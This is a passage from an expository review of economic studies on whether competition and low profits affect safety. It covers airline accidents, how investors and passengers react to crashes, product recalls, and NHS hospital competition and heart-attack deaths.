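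Managers can influence their own airline's profits but not the price of oil. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) therefore compared the monthly number of accidents and serious incidents at large US airlines from 1990 to 2014 with fuel prices, interest rates and stock-market volatility. Higher levels of all three were associated with more accidents three months later. A 10% rise in the price of fuel was followed by an 8–9% increase, or about one extra accident every two months.

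The fuel result is surprisingly large. Fuel makes up 20–30% of operating costs, so a 10% rise in its price adds 2–3% to an airline's costs and, if fares stay the same, takes about two or three points off its margin. Rose's estimate would then predict only 2–3% more accidents. Among the delays Stamolampros tried, the fuel result is also statistically significant only at three months. The results for interest rates and volatility depend less on the delay.

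Stamolampros also tried to find out whether managers or stressed employees were responsible. Airlines broke more workplace safety rules per inspection after fuel prices and interest rates rose, and those violations predicted accidents. Employees' satisfaction, measured by their Glassdoor reviews, did not predict accidents. He concludes that managers' decisions are the more likely cause. However, he had 286 months of data on violations and only 80 on reviews, so an effect of staff morale would have been harder to detect. An airline could also break workplace rules, which protect baggage handlers and mechanics from injury, without neglecting its aircraft.

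### Measuring competition directly

All of these studies start from an airline's finances or the state of the economy, but low profits have many causes besides competition. A more direct test would be to check whether airlines that face more rivals have more accidents. This is difficult to do route by route because, as Savage explains, airlines move the same aircraft and crews around their networks, so they have to choose one level of safety for the whole company. An airline facing fierce competition between Chicago and New York cannot easily cut maintenance on that route alone.

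Dao deals with this by measuring competition on routes and then averaging it for each airline. Dao first uses a 10% sample of US domestic tickets from 1993 to 2018 to estimate how many passengers an airline would lose if it raised its fares, then estimates how the airline's spending changes when it faces more competition. Spending could also affect competition, since lower costs attract new firms, so Dao uses changes in competition caused by budget airlines starting or ending nonstop flights in the airline's markets.

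Airlines that faced more competition spent less on food and other services, but their maintenance spending did not change significantly. We would expect the opposite if firms first cut what customers cannot see. Dao suggests this is because airlines know how much an accident would hurt them and because strict government rules on maintenance leave them little to cut. The second explanation fits the theory that safety regulation can protect quality even when margins are thin.

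Dao's conference paper is suggestive at best. Budget airlines choose where to fly, and they may prefer routes where the existing airlines have high costs, which would bias the estimates. A statistically insignificant change may also not be zero. Most importantly, Dao measures spending rather than accidents, and Kennet's engine histories suggest that maintenance is only a rough measure of safety.

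*Aviation Economics* (Sleiman, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, uses accident data and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Sleiman studied how many people were hurt in each US airline accident between 1995 and 2018 and found that injuries were worse when the market was less concentrated. He infers that airlines reinvest part of their excess profits in safety.

The evidence for this is weak. Sleiman studies how severe accidents were, so his result does not show that competition made them more likely. If airlines became better at preventing minor accidents, the average accident would be more severe even though passengers were safer. He also measures competition with a single national figure for each month. Because his model includes a separate effect for each year, the result depends on changes in concentration within a year, some of which are seasonal. Stamolampros also uses a national monthly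 concentration index (HHI) and finds fewer accidents when concentration rose, but the result is significant only at the 10% level.

A national HHI may even indicate less competition when competition has increased. After a series of mergers, four airlines held about 65% of the US market, which raised the index. Yet Dao estimates that passengers became more sensitive to fares over the same period, and average inflation-adjusted fares fell from around $500 in 1990 to $350 in 2018. When two airlines that share no routes merge, the national index rises although no passenger has fewer airlines to choose from.

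### What low profits imply about deregulation

There is reasonably good evidence that low profits make small and medium-sized airlines somewhat less safe, but the direct evidence on whether competition does so is poor. Lowering profits is therefore one plausible way that competition could cause accidents, though Rose says her result "does not argue for or against economic deregulation".

The effect of deregulation on safety depends partly on how much it reduced profits. Borenstein attributes the industry's losses to taxes, fuel costs and falls in demand as well as to low-cost rivals, so competition does not explain all of them. If competition permanently cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, Rose's main estimate would imply about 5% more accidents than otherwise, which is less than the accident rate normally falls in a year.

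The other question is whether airlines were spending the right amount on safety before 1978. If regulated fares had led them to spend more than passengers would have chosen to pay for, a small increase in risk might have been worth the lower fares, but if they were spending too little, any cut would have been harmful.

Rose thinks her findings are more useful for deciding where to send safety inspectors. They suggest watching small and medium-sized airlines whose profits are falling. Madsen would concentrate on airlines close to their profit targets, and Stamolampros would increase inspections across the industry when fuel prices rise.

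## What does a crash cost an airline or an aircraft maker?

An airline tempted to cut back on safety when profits fall has to weigh the savings against the cost of a crash. Most airlines have nearly complete insurance for their aircraft and for victims' claims, so a crash hurts the owners mainly by raising premiums and driving passengers away. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, point out that an airline cannot insure against losing passengers. If enough of them would leave after a crash, the airline has a reason to be careful even when an insurer would pay for everything else.

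### What shareholders lose

Borenstein and Zimmerman studied share prices after 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. Rose reports that in the 62 cases with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day and 1.5% over two days. That came to about $12 million in 1990 prices, which are also used for the other airline losses below.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989) divided 56 accidents from 1964–87 by cause. After the 34 crashes due to pilot error, the airline's shares fell by 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22–31 million. After the 22 crashes that were not the airline's fault, the fall was about half as large, but the estimate was very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney conclude that investors do not penalise blameless airlines. Rose replies that the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. Even if investors do penalise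 blameless airlines, an airline that expects to lose $20 million from any crash still has a reason to prevent the ones it can.

Higher insurance premiums explain part of the loss. Mitchell and Maloney estimate that an airline paid the equivalent of about 18% more a year for liability insurance over the five years after a crash that was its fault. Together with higher premiums for insuring the aircraft themselves, which are harder to estimate, the increase was worth about $10 million, or a third to a half of the fall in share value. So insurers take some account of an airline's own record, although they usually set premiums by the performance of the whole industry.

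Recent share-price falls have also been small. American Airlines' shares dipped after the Washington collision of January 2025. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) compares the dip with a 2020 study of 138 accidents involving US airlines, in which shares fell by an average of about 2.8% on the first full trading day. It also cites a 2004 study of more than 780 accidents, of which only 2–3% were serious enough to hurt the airline financially. *Turbulence Ahead?* (Businskyte, 2025), a master's thesis on accidents worldwide since 2015, found no statistically significant share-price reaction on average, though a fall of 1% or 2% is hard to distinguish from a share's ordinary daily movement.

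Even these falls may overstate the lasting damage. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. They concluded that such losses give managers no direct motive to improve safety.

### Do passengers go elsewhere?

Borenstein and Zimmerman compared the number of passengers an airline carried after a crash with their estimate of how many it would have carried without one. Between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes, a crash had virtually no effect. After 13 crashes in 1978–85, the airline involved lost passengers equal to 10–15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. An airline that carried a million passengers a month would have lost 100,000 to 150,000 in total, or about 1% of a year's traffic.

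We would expect this change if competition made safety more valuable to airlines, but the evidence for it is weak, because the estimate is based on 13 crashes and is marginally statistically significant at best.

The estimated loss of traffic is also hard to reconcile with the share prices. It implies that each airline lost more than $100 million in revenue on average, several times the fall in its market value. Flying with empty seats saves an airline very little, so most of the lost revenue should have come out of profit. The airlines that lost the most revenue also did not see the largest falls in their share prices. Rose calls the uncertainty around the revenue figure "enormous", and the share prices are probably the better guide. Savage adds that an airline may cut its fares after a crash to keep its passengers, which would hide some of the damage to demand.

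Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage reports that Wong and Yeh (2003) studied crashes there between 1981 and 1999 and found that the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months. The total loss was roughly half a month's traffic, about four times the American estimate. Other airlines' traffic also fell temporarily, by 5%.

Competition rewards careful airlines only if passengers switch to them. If people stop flying instead, a careless airline's crash also hurts careful ones. In the American data, rivals' traffic barely changed after most crashes. After the eight worst, each of which killed at least 100 people, it may have risen by 1% for a month, but rivals' share prices did not move. Taken literally, these results imply that most passengers who avoided the crashed airline did not fly at all, which Rose finds hard to believe.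 *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found signs in share prices that some passengers switched airlines and others stopped flying. Rivals that shared many routes with the crashed airline did better than those that shared few, which suggests that some passengers switched.

More recent studies show losses spreading to companies that had done nothing wrong. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in mid-air. *The "Blowout Effect" (2025)* finds that the shares of 19 aviation companies then lost nearly 5% of their value, or $27 billion in total. Every airline's shares in the group fell, though investigators blamed none of the airlines. However, this is a single event, and any other bad news for aviation in the same days would have added to the figure.

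*The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) found that after a crash, the engine makers' shares fell by an average of 1.64% in one day. Six months later, they had underperformed the market index by over 6.5%. The shares lost value whether or not the engines had contributed to the crash. An engine maker can't prevent a pilot's mistake, so losses after crashes its engines didn't contribute to give it little reason to build a safer engine.

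### The DC-10

The best-known attempt to show that reputation disciplines aircraft makers concerns the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-bodied jet with three engines. According to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, the jet entered service in 1972 during unusually intense competition. The market had room for only two makers of wide-bodied jets, and Boeing was already well established with its 747, so either McDonnell Douglas or Lockheed would have to withdraw at a heavy loss.

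On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which made the plane, lost about 10% of its market value, roughly $100 million, in four days. In early June the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate, which grounded all DC-10s indefinitely, and McDonnell Douglas's shares fell by another 10%.

These losses were much larger than anything the company would have to pay for the accident itself, so investors apparently expected it to sell fewer aircraft. The economist Andrew Chalk argued in 1986 that market forces could therefore compel makers to invest in safety even if passengers knew nothing about the engineering.

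Researchers disagree about how much McDonnell Douglas lost in the end. Its shares partly recovered when new evidence pointed to improper maintenance as the likely cause of the crash. Chalk calculated that the shares were still down 14–22% at various dates in July, a statistically significant loss. Gordon Karels (1989) tried to reproduce this and got results ranging from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, none of them statistically significant.

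Such disagreements are common when an event study covers several weeks. If a company's shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, those movements typically add up to a rise or fall of about 11% over thirty trading days (2% × √30), so a net fall of 20% could be chance. The immediate falls are much easier to attribute to the crash and the grounding, because other news had less time to affect the price.

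Rose disputes Chalk's explanation as well as his figures. Investors may have been estimating the cost of meeting the FAA's demands rather than the cost of a damaged reputation. The FAA can order makers and airlines to inspect, replace or redesign parts at great expense. By withdrawing the DC-10's certificate, it also raised the possibility that McDonnell Douglas would have to modify the plane extensively before selling another.

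Airline shares fit this explanation well. Karels found that shares in American and other airlines with DC-10s fell about 2% after the crash, which could have been chance. When the FAA announced the grounding, American fell 5.3% and the other DC-10 operators 2.9%, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. In *The Relationship Between the Equity Return Levels of Airline Companies and Unanticipated Events*, Mansur, Cochran and Froio (1989) also found that investors distinguished between airlines by how many DC-10s they had. An airline with many grounded aircraft loses revenue immediately, whatever passengers think of the plane.

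Passengers did not seem to think much worse of the DC-10 after the crash. Barnett and Lofaso (1983) compared its share of traffic on 18 routes in the six months before and after, and found no systematic change. They had no data on fares, so airlines might have kept their passengers by offering discounts.

Ten years later, on 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulic system. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1990) examined travel agents' bookings on 14 routes and found that, in the first two weeks after the crash, about one in three passengers who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 avoided it. Within eight weeks, the DC-10's share of bookings was within 10% of its earlier level, and airlines did not appear to have cut fares to win passengers back.

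The FAA did not ground the DC-10 this time, and investors hardly reacted. McDonnell Douglas's shares fell by 0.9% the next day, when the whole market fell by 0.7%, and rose over the following week. Shareholders did not seem to expect to lose money from any damage that a suspected design flaw did to the company's reputation.

Chalk has two good defences. First, the initial 10% fall in 1979 came before the FAA withdrew the certificate, although investors may have seen some regulatory action coming. Second, airlines buy the aircraft and know far more about their faults than passengers do, so a maker could lose orders even if no passenger changed a booking.

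Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, extended the test to 19 crashes in which a failure of the aircraft played a part. The maker lost an average of about 4% of its value, or $21 million, over five trading days, and Chalk concludes that regulation and lawsuits cannot explain the whole loss. But Rose found no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed in Chalk's data, so the 1979 DC-10 crash probably accounts for much of the average. Chance and Ferris (1987) found no effect on makers across 46 accidents, though they did not separate crashes caused by the aircraft from the rest.

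Rose's explanation seems more likely, because investors reacted strongly when the FAA intervened and barely at all when it did not, but two crashes are too few to settle the question. The answer matters for policy because a penalty that comes from the regulator would disappear without the regulator, no matter how many makers were competing.

International evidence also suggests that regulators affect airline safety. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) compared airlines in seventy countries between 1990 and 2016, adjusting for their financial health. Airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter laws and stronger enforcement, and in countries with good air transport infrastructure. The same countries often have both strong regulation and good infrastructure, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

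### Is the penalty large enough to deter?

Borenstein and Zimmerman describe the loss to an airline's shareholders as "quite small relative to the total social cost of the accident". Suppose a crash kills 100 people, and society would be willing to pay $2 million in 1990 prices to prevent each death. The harm is then $200 million, not counting the aircraft. The estimated losses to shareholders, $12–31 million, are 6–16% of that.

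Suppose a new inspection would cost $50,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of such a crash by one in a thousand. It would be well worth doing, because it would prevent $200,000 of expected harm a year. But it would save shareholders only $12,000–31,000, so an airline that cared only about its share price would not do it. Insurers do compensate victims' families, but if premiums depend mainly on the whole industry's record, other airlines pay for much of that compensation through their own premiums.

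This calculation uses the average penalty for a crash, but an airline caught neglecting safety might lose far more. Rose points out that even a very careful airline has some risk of crashing, so passengers may learn little from a crash. Suppose one airline in ten neglects safety and is therefore twice as likely to crash as the others. After an airline crashes, the chance that it neglects safety rises from 10% to only 18%. A well-informed passenger would then estimate that flying with it is about 7% riskier than before, which is little reason to change airlines.

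Small penalties could therefore have two explanations. Passengers might be ready to ruin any airline they catch cheating, so that airlines don't dare to cheat and the crashes we observe are mostly bad luck. Or passengers might not know or care which airlines are dangerous. Event studies can't show which explanation is right. Savage says that some airlines with notoriously poor records have had to shrink or close, which suggests that the threat of ruin is real in extreme cases. But carelessness is not always the cause of ruin. Akyildirim and colleagues mention Malaysia Airlines, which the government nationalised after it lost two aircraft in 2014, one of them to a missile over Ukraine.

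The penalty for an ordinary crash is therefore too small to make an airline take full account of the harm. Fear of becoming notorious may add to the deterrent, but no one has measured by how much. The good safety record of American airlines is weak evidence that the two together are enough, because the FAA inspects every airline and that may explain the record.

### Why airlines seldom advertise safety

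Savage observes that the safest airlines almost never advertise that they are safer than their competitors, although airlines and their trade associations gladly point out that flying is safer than driving. If passengers chose airlines by their safety, we might expect the safest ones to advertise it.

Passengers care about crashes. Savage describes a 1978 survey in which commercial aviation aroused the most dread of 30 common risks, well ahead of handguns and motorcycles. The press covers crashes heavily. In the year from October 1988, Barnett counted 51 front-page stories in the *New York Times* about the dangers of commercial jets. That was 138 stories for every 1,000 deaths, compared with 0.02 for every 1,000 cancer deaths.

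Passengers lack a way to compare airlines' safety. Figures on pilots' errors or engine shutdowns would be more informative than the occasional crash, but they are hard to obtain and interpret. Information about training and maintenance is generally not public, and even professionals do not know exactly how spending on them affects the chance of a crash. An airline that paid for exceptional safety would therefore struggle to convince passengers that its tickets were worth more.

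Advertising might not solve this, because an airline that claims to crash less often than its rivals reminds people that aircraft crash. Such a claim could reduce demand for all airlines, including the one advertising. The industry also considers these comparisons in poor taste. Instead, airlines mention their experienced mechanics, or offer good service and hope passengers will assume the maintenance is equally good.

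That assumption is not very reliable. Rhoades and Waguespack compared service complaints with safety problems at US airlines in 1991–97. They found no relationship at nine major airlines, but at 21 regional airlines more complaints went with more safety incidents.

Savage gives two exceptions where differences in safety, real or imagined, are visible enough to affect competition. The first is intercontinental routes where airlines from rich and poor countries compete. Barnett (2010) estimated the risk of death per flight in 2000–07 at about 1 in 14 million for airlines from traditional first-world countries, 1 in 2 million for those from newly rich or industrialising countries, and 1 in 800,000 for those from the rest of the developing world. Differences between countries within each group could be due to chance, so passengers can get most of the information in these figures just from knowing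 where an airline is based.

The second is routes where small regional jets compete with larger aircraft. For instance, when Delta began flying between Chicago and New York's LaGuardia airport, it used a regional partner's jets, while United and American flew larger ones. Many people believe that smaller aircraft are less safe and that regional pilots have less experience and work longer hours. Savage leaves open whether they are right and whether the airline that seems less safe has to charge less to fill its seats.

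## What do recalls cost, and does competition cause more of them?

Recalls are much more common than plane crashes, so economists have more cases to study when asking whether markets punish unsafe products. In a recall, a manufacturer takes a defective product off the market or offers to repair it, sometimes because a regulator insists.

Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman presented the classic study of recall costs at the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984) and published it in 1985. They began with 32 American drug recalls from 1974–82, most of them among the largest or most hazardous. In the two weeks around the news, the maker's shares fell by an average of 6.13%. The direct cost, which they usually estimated by treating every recalled unit as worthless, was only 0.53% of the company's value, so shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost.

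The most expensive example is Johnson & Johnson's recall of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, after someone poisoned capsules. Recalling the capsules, repackaging them and winning back customers cost about $100 million, but the company's market value fell by more than $1 billion.

Jarrell and Peltzman also studied 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The recalling company's shares lost an average of 1.6% of their value over eleven trading days, or about $200 for each recalled car. General Motors' figures for 1982 imply that a recall cost it only about $35 a car.

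Recalls also lowered the share prices of rival companies, which might have been expected to gain. Other drug companies' shares fell by about 1.2% on average, and the other two carmakers' by 1.0%. In total, rivals' shareholders lost more than the recalling company's own. Gerard Butters, a Federal Trade Commission economist who commented on the paper, estimated that for each dollar of direct cost in a drug recall, the company's own shareholders lost about $12 and its rivals' shareholders lost another $25–50.

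### How much of this holds up

Butters doubted the real damage was so large. If each of the 32 drug recalls had permanently cut the industry's value by just over 1%, together they would have removed more than a quarter of it. He suspected investors overreact to recalls. He also pointed out that these companies were all under federal safety regulation, so investors may have feared tighter rules as much as lost customers. Rose made the same objection to Chalk's study of the DC-10.

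A large fall in a company's share price can still be much smaller than the harm its product did. The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device implicated in the deaths of some users, and its maker, A. H. Robins, lost about $150 million in market value in 1974. Jarrell and Peltzman put the eventual cost of lawsuits at only $38 million in 1974 terms, and this was their main example of why the penalty might even exceed the harm. But Robins went bankrupt in 1985 because of Dalkon Shield claims, and the fund to pay them came to more than $2 billion. Even discounted at the 10% a year that Jarrell and Peltzman used, that is more than three times what shareholders lost in 1974.

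The car results are weaker than the drug results. Before 1975, shareholders' average loss was 0.55%, which could easily be due to chance, and rivals' shares rose slightly. Almost all the evidence comes from 1975–81, when American carmakers were also struggling with foreign competition. Their shares fell much less, though, in periods without recalls. Larger recalls did not reliably cost shareholders more, perhaps because the cost of a repair ranged from about $10 to $1,000 a car.

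Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, re-examined the car recalls and found no statistically significant loss. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, reviewed six share-price studies, and this was the only one with such a result. Davidson and Worrell (1992), in *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, also found losses outside the car industry, and the losses were larger when the company replaced the product.

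We can be fairly confident that recalls usually cost shareholders money, but the size of the loss for cars and the effect on rivals are uncertain. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, finds that rivals' shares rose in the short term.

Even a large penalty may not be large enough. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic models a firm whose price and value drop after each recall and then recover steadily until the next defect. He estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value, but that society gets only 26% of the benefit it would get if buyers could write quality into a contract. He proposes taxing recalls and paying firms a steady subsidy. His estimates rely on share-price reactions to recalls, so they are no more certain than the measurements of those reactions.

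### How customers respond

Freedman and colleagues also looked at what customers bought after a wave of toy recalls in 2007. American regulators announced 82 toy recalls that year, up from 38 in 2006. About half were for lead, mostly in paint, and 95% involved toys made in China. Some of Mattel's recalled toys had nearly 200 times the legal limit for lead. A toy that may contain lead is a credence good, because buyers can't detect the lead without a test and the damage to a child's brain may not show for years.

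Freedman and colleagues used a consumer panel to estimate sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. Most of the recalled toys were no longer on sale, so any change in demand had to come from parents drawing conclusions about other toys. When a manufacturer had recalled one type of toy, its Christmas sales of that type were about 30% lower than they would have been without the recall. But manufacturers that had recalled nothing also sold fewer toys, about 25% fewer than in 2005.

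The large manufacturers avoided much of the loss in sales. Mattel had twelve recalls, yet its Christmas sales of these toys fell by 18% (after adjusting for sales earlier in the year), compared with 25% for the whole market. Customers who avoided one type of Mattel toy often bought another, and many may not have known that Fisher-Price belongs to Mattel. RC2, which depended heavily on toy vehicles, did much worse. After it recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys, its sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%. Tomy, which also sold mainly toy vehicles, had no recalls, but its sales still fell by more than the market average.

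Recalls that produced more than 100 news stories in a month reduced sales of the affected type of toy by about 35%, while those with fewer than ten stories had no detectable effect. All the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the difference may partly reflect something about Mattel. Still, it suggests that an official announcement does little to reduce a firm's sales if few people hear about it.

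The industry-wide fall is harder to attribute to the recalls, because nobody knows what parents would have bought without them. The fall is 25% with the adjustment for earlier sales but 13% without it. A government survey found that households spent more on toys and games that Christmas, perhaps because they bought fewer but more expensive ones. But book sales held steady and video game sales rose, so a general fall in spending doesn't obviously explain the drop in toy sales.

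Share prices also fell gradually. Toy companies with recalls lost 25.6% of their value between late May and the end of 2007, compared with 7.6% for those without. In the three days around each recall, the average fall was 0.37%, which could be chance. An event study limited to those days would have missed most of the decline, whatever caused it.

### Sharing a reputation

The Volkswagen scandal is a clearer case of customers punishing companies for something a rival did. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimate that the scandal lowered the value American buyers placed on cars from other German makers by an average of $2,057, and left those makers' annual sales 34.6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

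In an earlier version of their paper, Bachmann and colleagues separate the effect of damage to German carmakers' shared reputation from the effect of buyers turning against diesel. They find that the damaged reputation was the main cause of the other German makers' lost sales. Some customers left Volkswagen for BMW or Mercedes-Benz, but too few to make up for that damage. Internet searches and Twitter messages are also consistent with people thinking less of German carmakers in general.

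The case differs from most recalls because Volkswagen cheated deliberately and the extra pollution mainly harmed people other than its customers. Buyers may have reacted more to the dishonesty than to any danger. Even so, the scandal hurt companies that could not have prevented it.

### Competition, debt and the number of recalls

The studies above measure what happens after a product fails. The most direct evidence on whether competition makes products fail more often comes from *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018), which examined 939 recalls by 64 drug companies from 2002 to 2014. Companies facing more competition had more recalls of drugs that could seriously harm patients, but fewer minor recalls.

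The researchers suggest in an interview, *Pressure To Produce Cheaper Generics Linked to More Hazardous Drug Recalls*, that pressure to make drugs ever more cheaply may lead to more hazardous products. They suggest that minor recalls fell because a company can often choose whether to announce one, and may keep quiet when competition is fierce to avoid bad publicity.

The number of recalls thus depends both on how often products fail and on how readily firms admit it. Suppose a drug company with few rivals makes ten defective batches a year and recalls eight. New competitors then force it to cut costs, and it makes fourteen defective batches a year but recalls only seven. Recalls have fallen although defects have risen by 40%, so anyone who measured safety by the number of recalls would wrongly conclude that competition had made the drugs safer.

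A company would find it hard to hide a defect that could kill patients, so the rise in severe recalls suggests that competition caused more defects. More defects alone would not explain the fall in minor recalls, which suggests that competition also made companies more secretive.

However, companies seem to have some choice about severe recalls too. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affected the number of severe voluntary recalls but not of minor ones. If companies in competitive markets attract more attention from reporters or inspectors, they could make severe recalls more often without having severe defects more often.

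Drugs with many makers also tend to be older generics, whose factories and ingredients may differ from those of newer drugs for reasons that have little to do with competition. The study is good evidence that competition is correlated with dangerous drug defects, but weaker evidence that it causes them.

Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) review four decades of research and find that scholars disagree about what a recall is. Some treat it as bad news about a product, others as a result of short-sighted management, and others as a sign of whether a firm learns from its mistakes. They also point out in *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* that companies and regulators use different words for similar actions. Boeing, for instance, dealt with a problem in the wings of some 737s in 2019 by issuing a "service bulletin". Differences in recall totals between industries may therefore reflect terminology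 more than safety.

Debt may also cause recalls. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) finds that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of defaulting on it, are more likely to have recalls, and that their recalls are more frequent and more severe.

Bad management could cause both large debts and faulty products, so Kini and colleagues also look at two events that cut cash flow across a whole industry, which no single company's managers caused. The companies with more debt again had more recalls. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a later study of China and the United States, attributes the result to companies investing too little when debt leaves them short of cash.

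The finding fits Rose's evidence on less profitable airlines. As with her airline incidents, under-reporting is unlikely to explain it, because under-reporting would make companies in financial trouble look safer. But the finding supports only part of the argument that competition causes recalls. Competition would also have to leave companies short of cash, and companies borrow for many reasons, such as to pay for a takeover.

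### Would an industry police itself?

Companies have a common interest in preventing recalls that hurt their whole industry. Jarrell and Peltzman suggested that companies might have more room to cooperate on design and inspection than economists had thought. But each company still decides how much to spend on its own products without considering the losses its failures impose on rivals.

Suppose there are three carmakers of equal size, and a recall by any one of them costs each of them $50 million. Each could prevent its own recall for $70 million. Preventing one recall would save the industry $150 million but save the company paying for it only $50 million, so none of them pays. If all three paid, each would spend $70 million and avoid losing $150 million from the three recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman found that losses were nearly equal in 1975–81, when the recalling company's shares fell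 by 2.5% and its rivals' shares fell by 2.4%.

Three large companies might agree on common standards and monitor one another. This would be much harder in an industry like toys, where Mattel and Hasbro had about 30% of the market and every other company had less than 4%. A small toymaker bears very little of the damage it does to the industry, so it has the most to gain from leaving safety to others.

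Companies can also protect a shared reputation without making anything safer. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* describes drug companies that respond to the threat of a competitor's recall by marketing the whole category of drugs more heavily. Companies that fear bad publicity for their industry might encourage each other to keep quiet about defects.

Where customers switch to rivals instead, as the rise in rivals' shares in the 1990–2014 data suggests, each company has its own reason to be careful, as airlines do. When one company's recall also hurts its rivals, the industry has a good reason to want common safety standards, but each company has a reason to free-ride unless someone can check its products and punish it for cheating. After the toy recalls of 2007, Congress set a stricter standard itself, passing a law in 2008 that cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to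 90.

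## Do hospitals that compete at fixed prices have fewer deaths?

Airlines, toymakers and carmakers set their own prices, so competition can reduce the profit margins that make a good reputation worth protecting. Hospitals cannot compete on price for NHS or Medicare patients, because the government fixes it. If competition harms safety mainly by lowering prices, it should not make these hospitals less safe, and the need to attract patients might make them safer.

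### The English reform of 2006

Taxes fund the NHS, and patients pay nothing for hospital treatment. Before 2006, local health authorities negotiated contracts with hospitals, and patients who needed a planned operation mostly had to use the hospitals their authority had chosen. In 2006 the government required family doctors (GPs) to offer these patients at least four hospitals. From 2008 patients could choose any hospital, public or private, that met NHS standards and accepted its prices.

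The government also replaced negotiated prices with a fixed national price for each type of treatment, so a hospital's income now depended on how many patients it attracted. The government phased in the fixed prices from 2003 and extended them to almost all hospital care in 2006. A new booking system showed each hospital's waiting times, and in 2007 the government opened a website with death rates, infection rates and other measures of quality.

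NHS hospitals have no shareholders, but Gaynor and colleagues point out that managers could lose their jobs if their hospital performed badly, and that the government gave financial results a lot of weight. The most successful hospitals could also keep and reinvest any surplus.

Few people have the same operation many times, so a badly treated patient usually can't punish a hospital by going elsewhere next time. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) argues that GPs solve this problem, because they keep referring patients and hear how earlier patients got on. This gives hospitals the repeat business that Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation requires. However, *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) estimates that the average practice has only about six hip-replacement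 patients a year, which gives its GPs little evidence for judging a hospital.

The share of hip and knee patients who went to their nearest hospital fell from just under 70% in 2002/3 to just over 46% in 2010/11, although new private clinics probably explain part of the change. It is less clear that patients who travelled further were looking for better care. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) describes evidence that patients made little use of the published data and relied on their own experience and their GPs, who had no reliable data either. Moscelli and colleagues put the quality elasticity of demand at about 0.1 for hip replacements and heart bypasses, so a hospital that improved its quality by 10% would attract only about 1% more patients.

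### Why researchers count heart-attack deaths

The reform let patients choose where to have planned operations. Yet the best-known studies of it count deaths among heart-attack patients, whom ambulances usually take to the nearest suitable hospital.

Deaths after planned surgery are too rare to be useful for comparing hospitals. In 2008, 11.7% of emergency heart-attack patients in England died within 30 days, compared with 0.2% of patients who had a planned hip replacement. A hospital that treated 300 of each would expect about 35 heart-attack deaths and fewer than one death after a hip replacement. Heart-attack deaths are also a useful measure because prompt and correct treatment greatly affects whether patients survive, and because hospitals cannot easily hide a death.

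Death rates are a better measure of hospital quality for these patients because they don't choose their hospital. If the sickest patients sought out the best surgeons, the best hospitals could have the most deaths and appear to be the worst.

The drawback is that researchers must assume that competing for one group of patients improves the care of another. Cooper and colleagues expect hospitals to compete for planned operations by improving management, auditing clinical work and buying better equipment, which should benefit emergency patients too.

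### Two studies that found fewer deaths

Cooper and colleagues studied 433,325 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. To measure competition, they drew a circle around each GP practice, wide enough to include 95% of its patients' journeys for planned operations. They then calculated the HHI of the hospitals inside the circle, on a scale from 0 to 1, and took its negative logarithm. The result rises with competition, from 0 for a monopoly to 0.69 for two equal-sized hospitals and 1.39 for four.

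They then checked whether the trend in heart-attack mortality changed in mid-2006. Before that date, death rates adjusted for patients' age, income and other illnesses fell at about the same speed in areas with more and less competition, as a difference-in-differences study requires.

After mid-2006, each extra point on the index was associated with an additional fall in the death rate of 0.14 percentage points per quarter. One standard deviation of the index is about 0.56, roughly the difference between an area with four equal-sized hospitals and one with seven. In areas with that much more competition, the death rate therefore fell faster by 0.14 × 4 × 0.56 = 0.31 percentage points a year. The average death rate over the whole period was 13.82%. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year.

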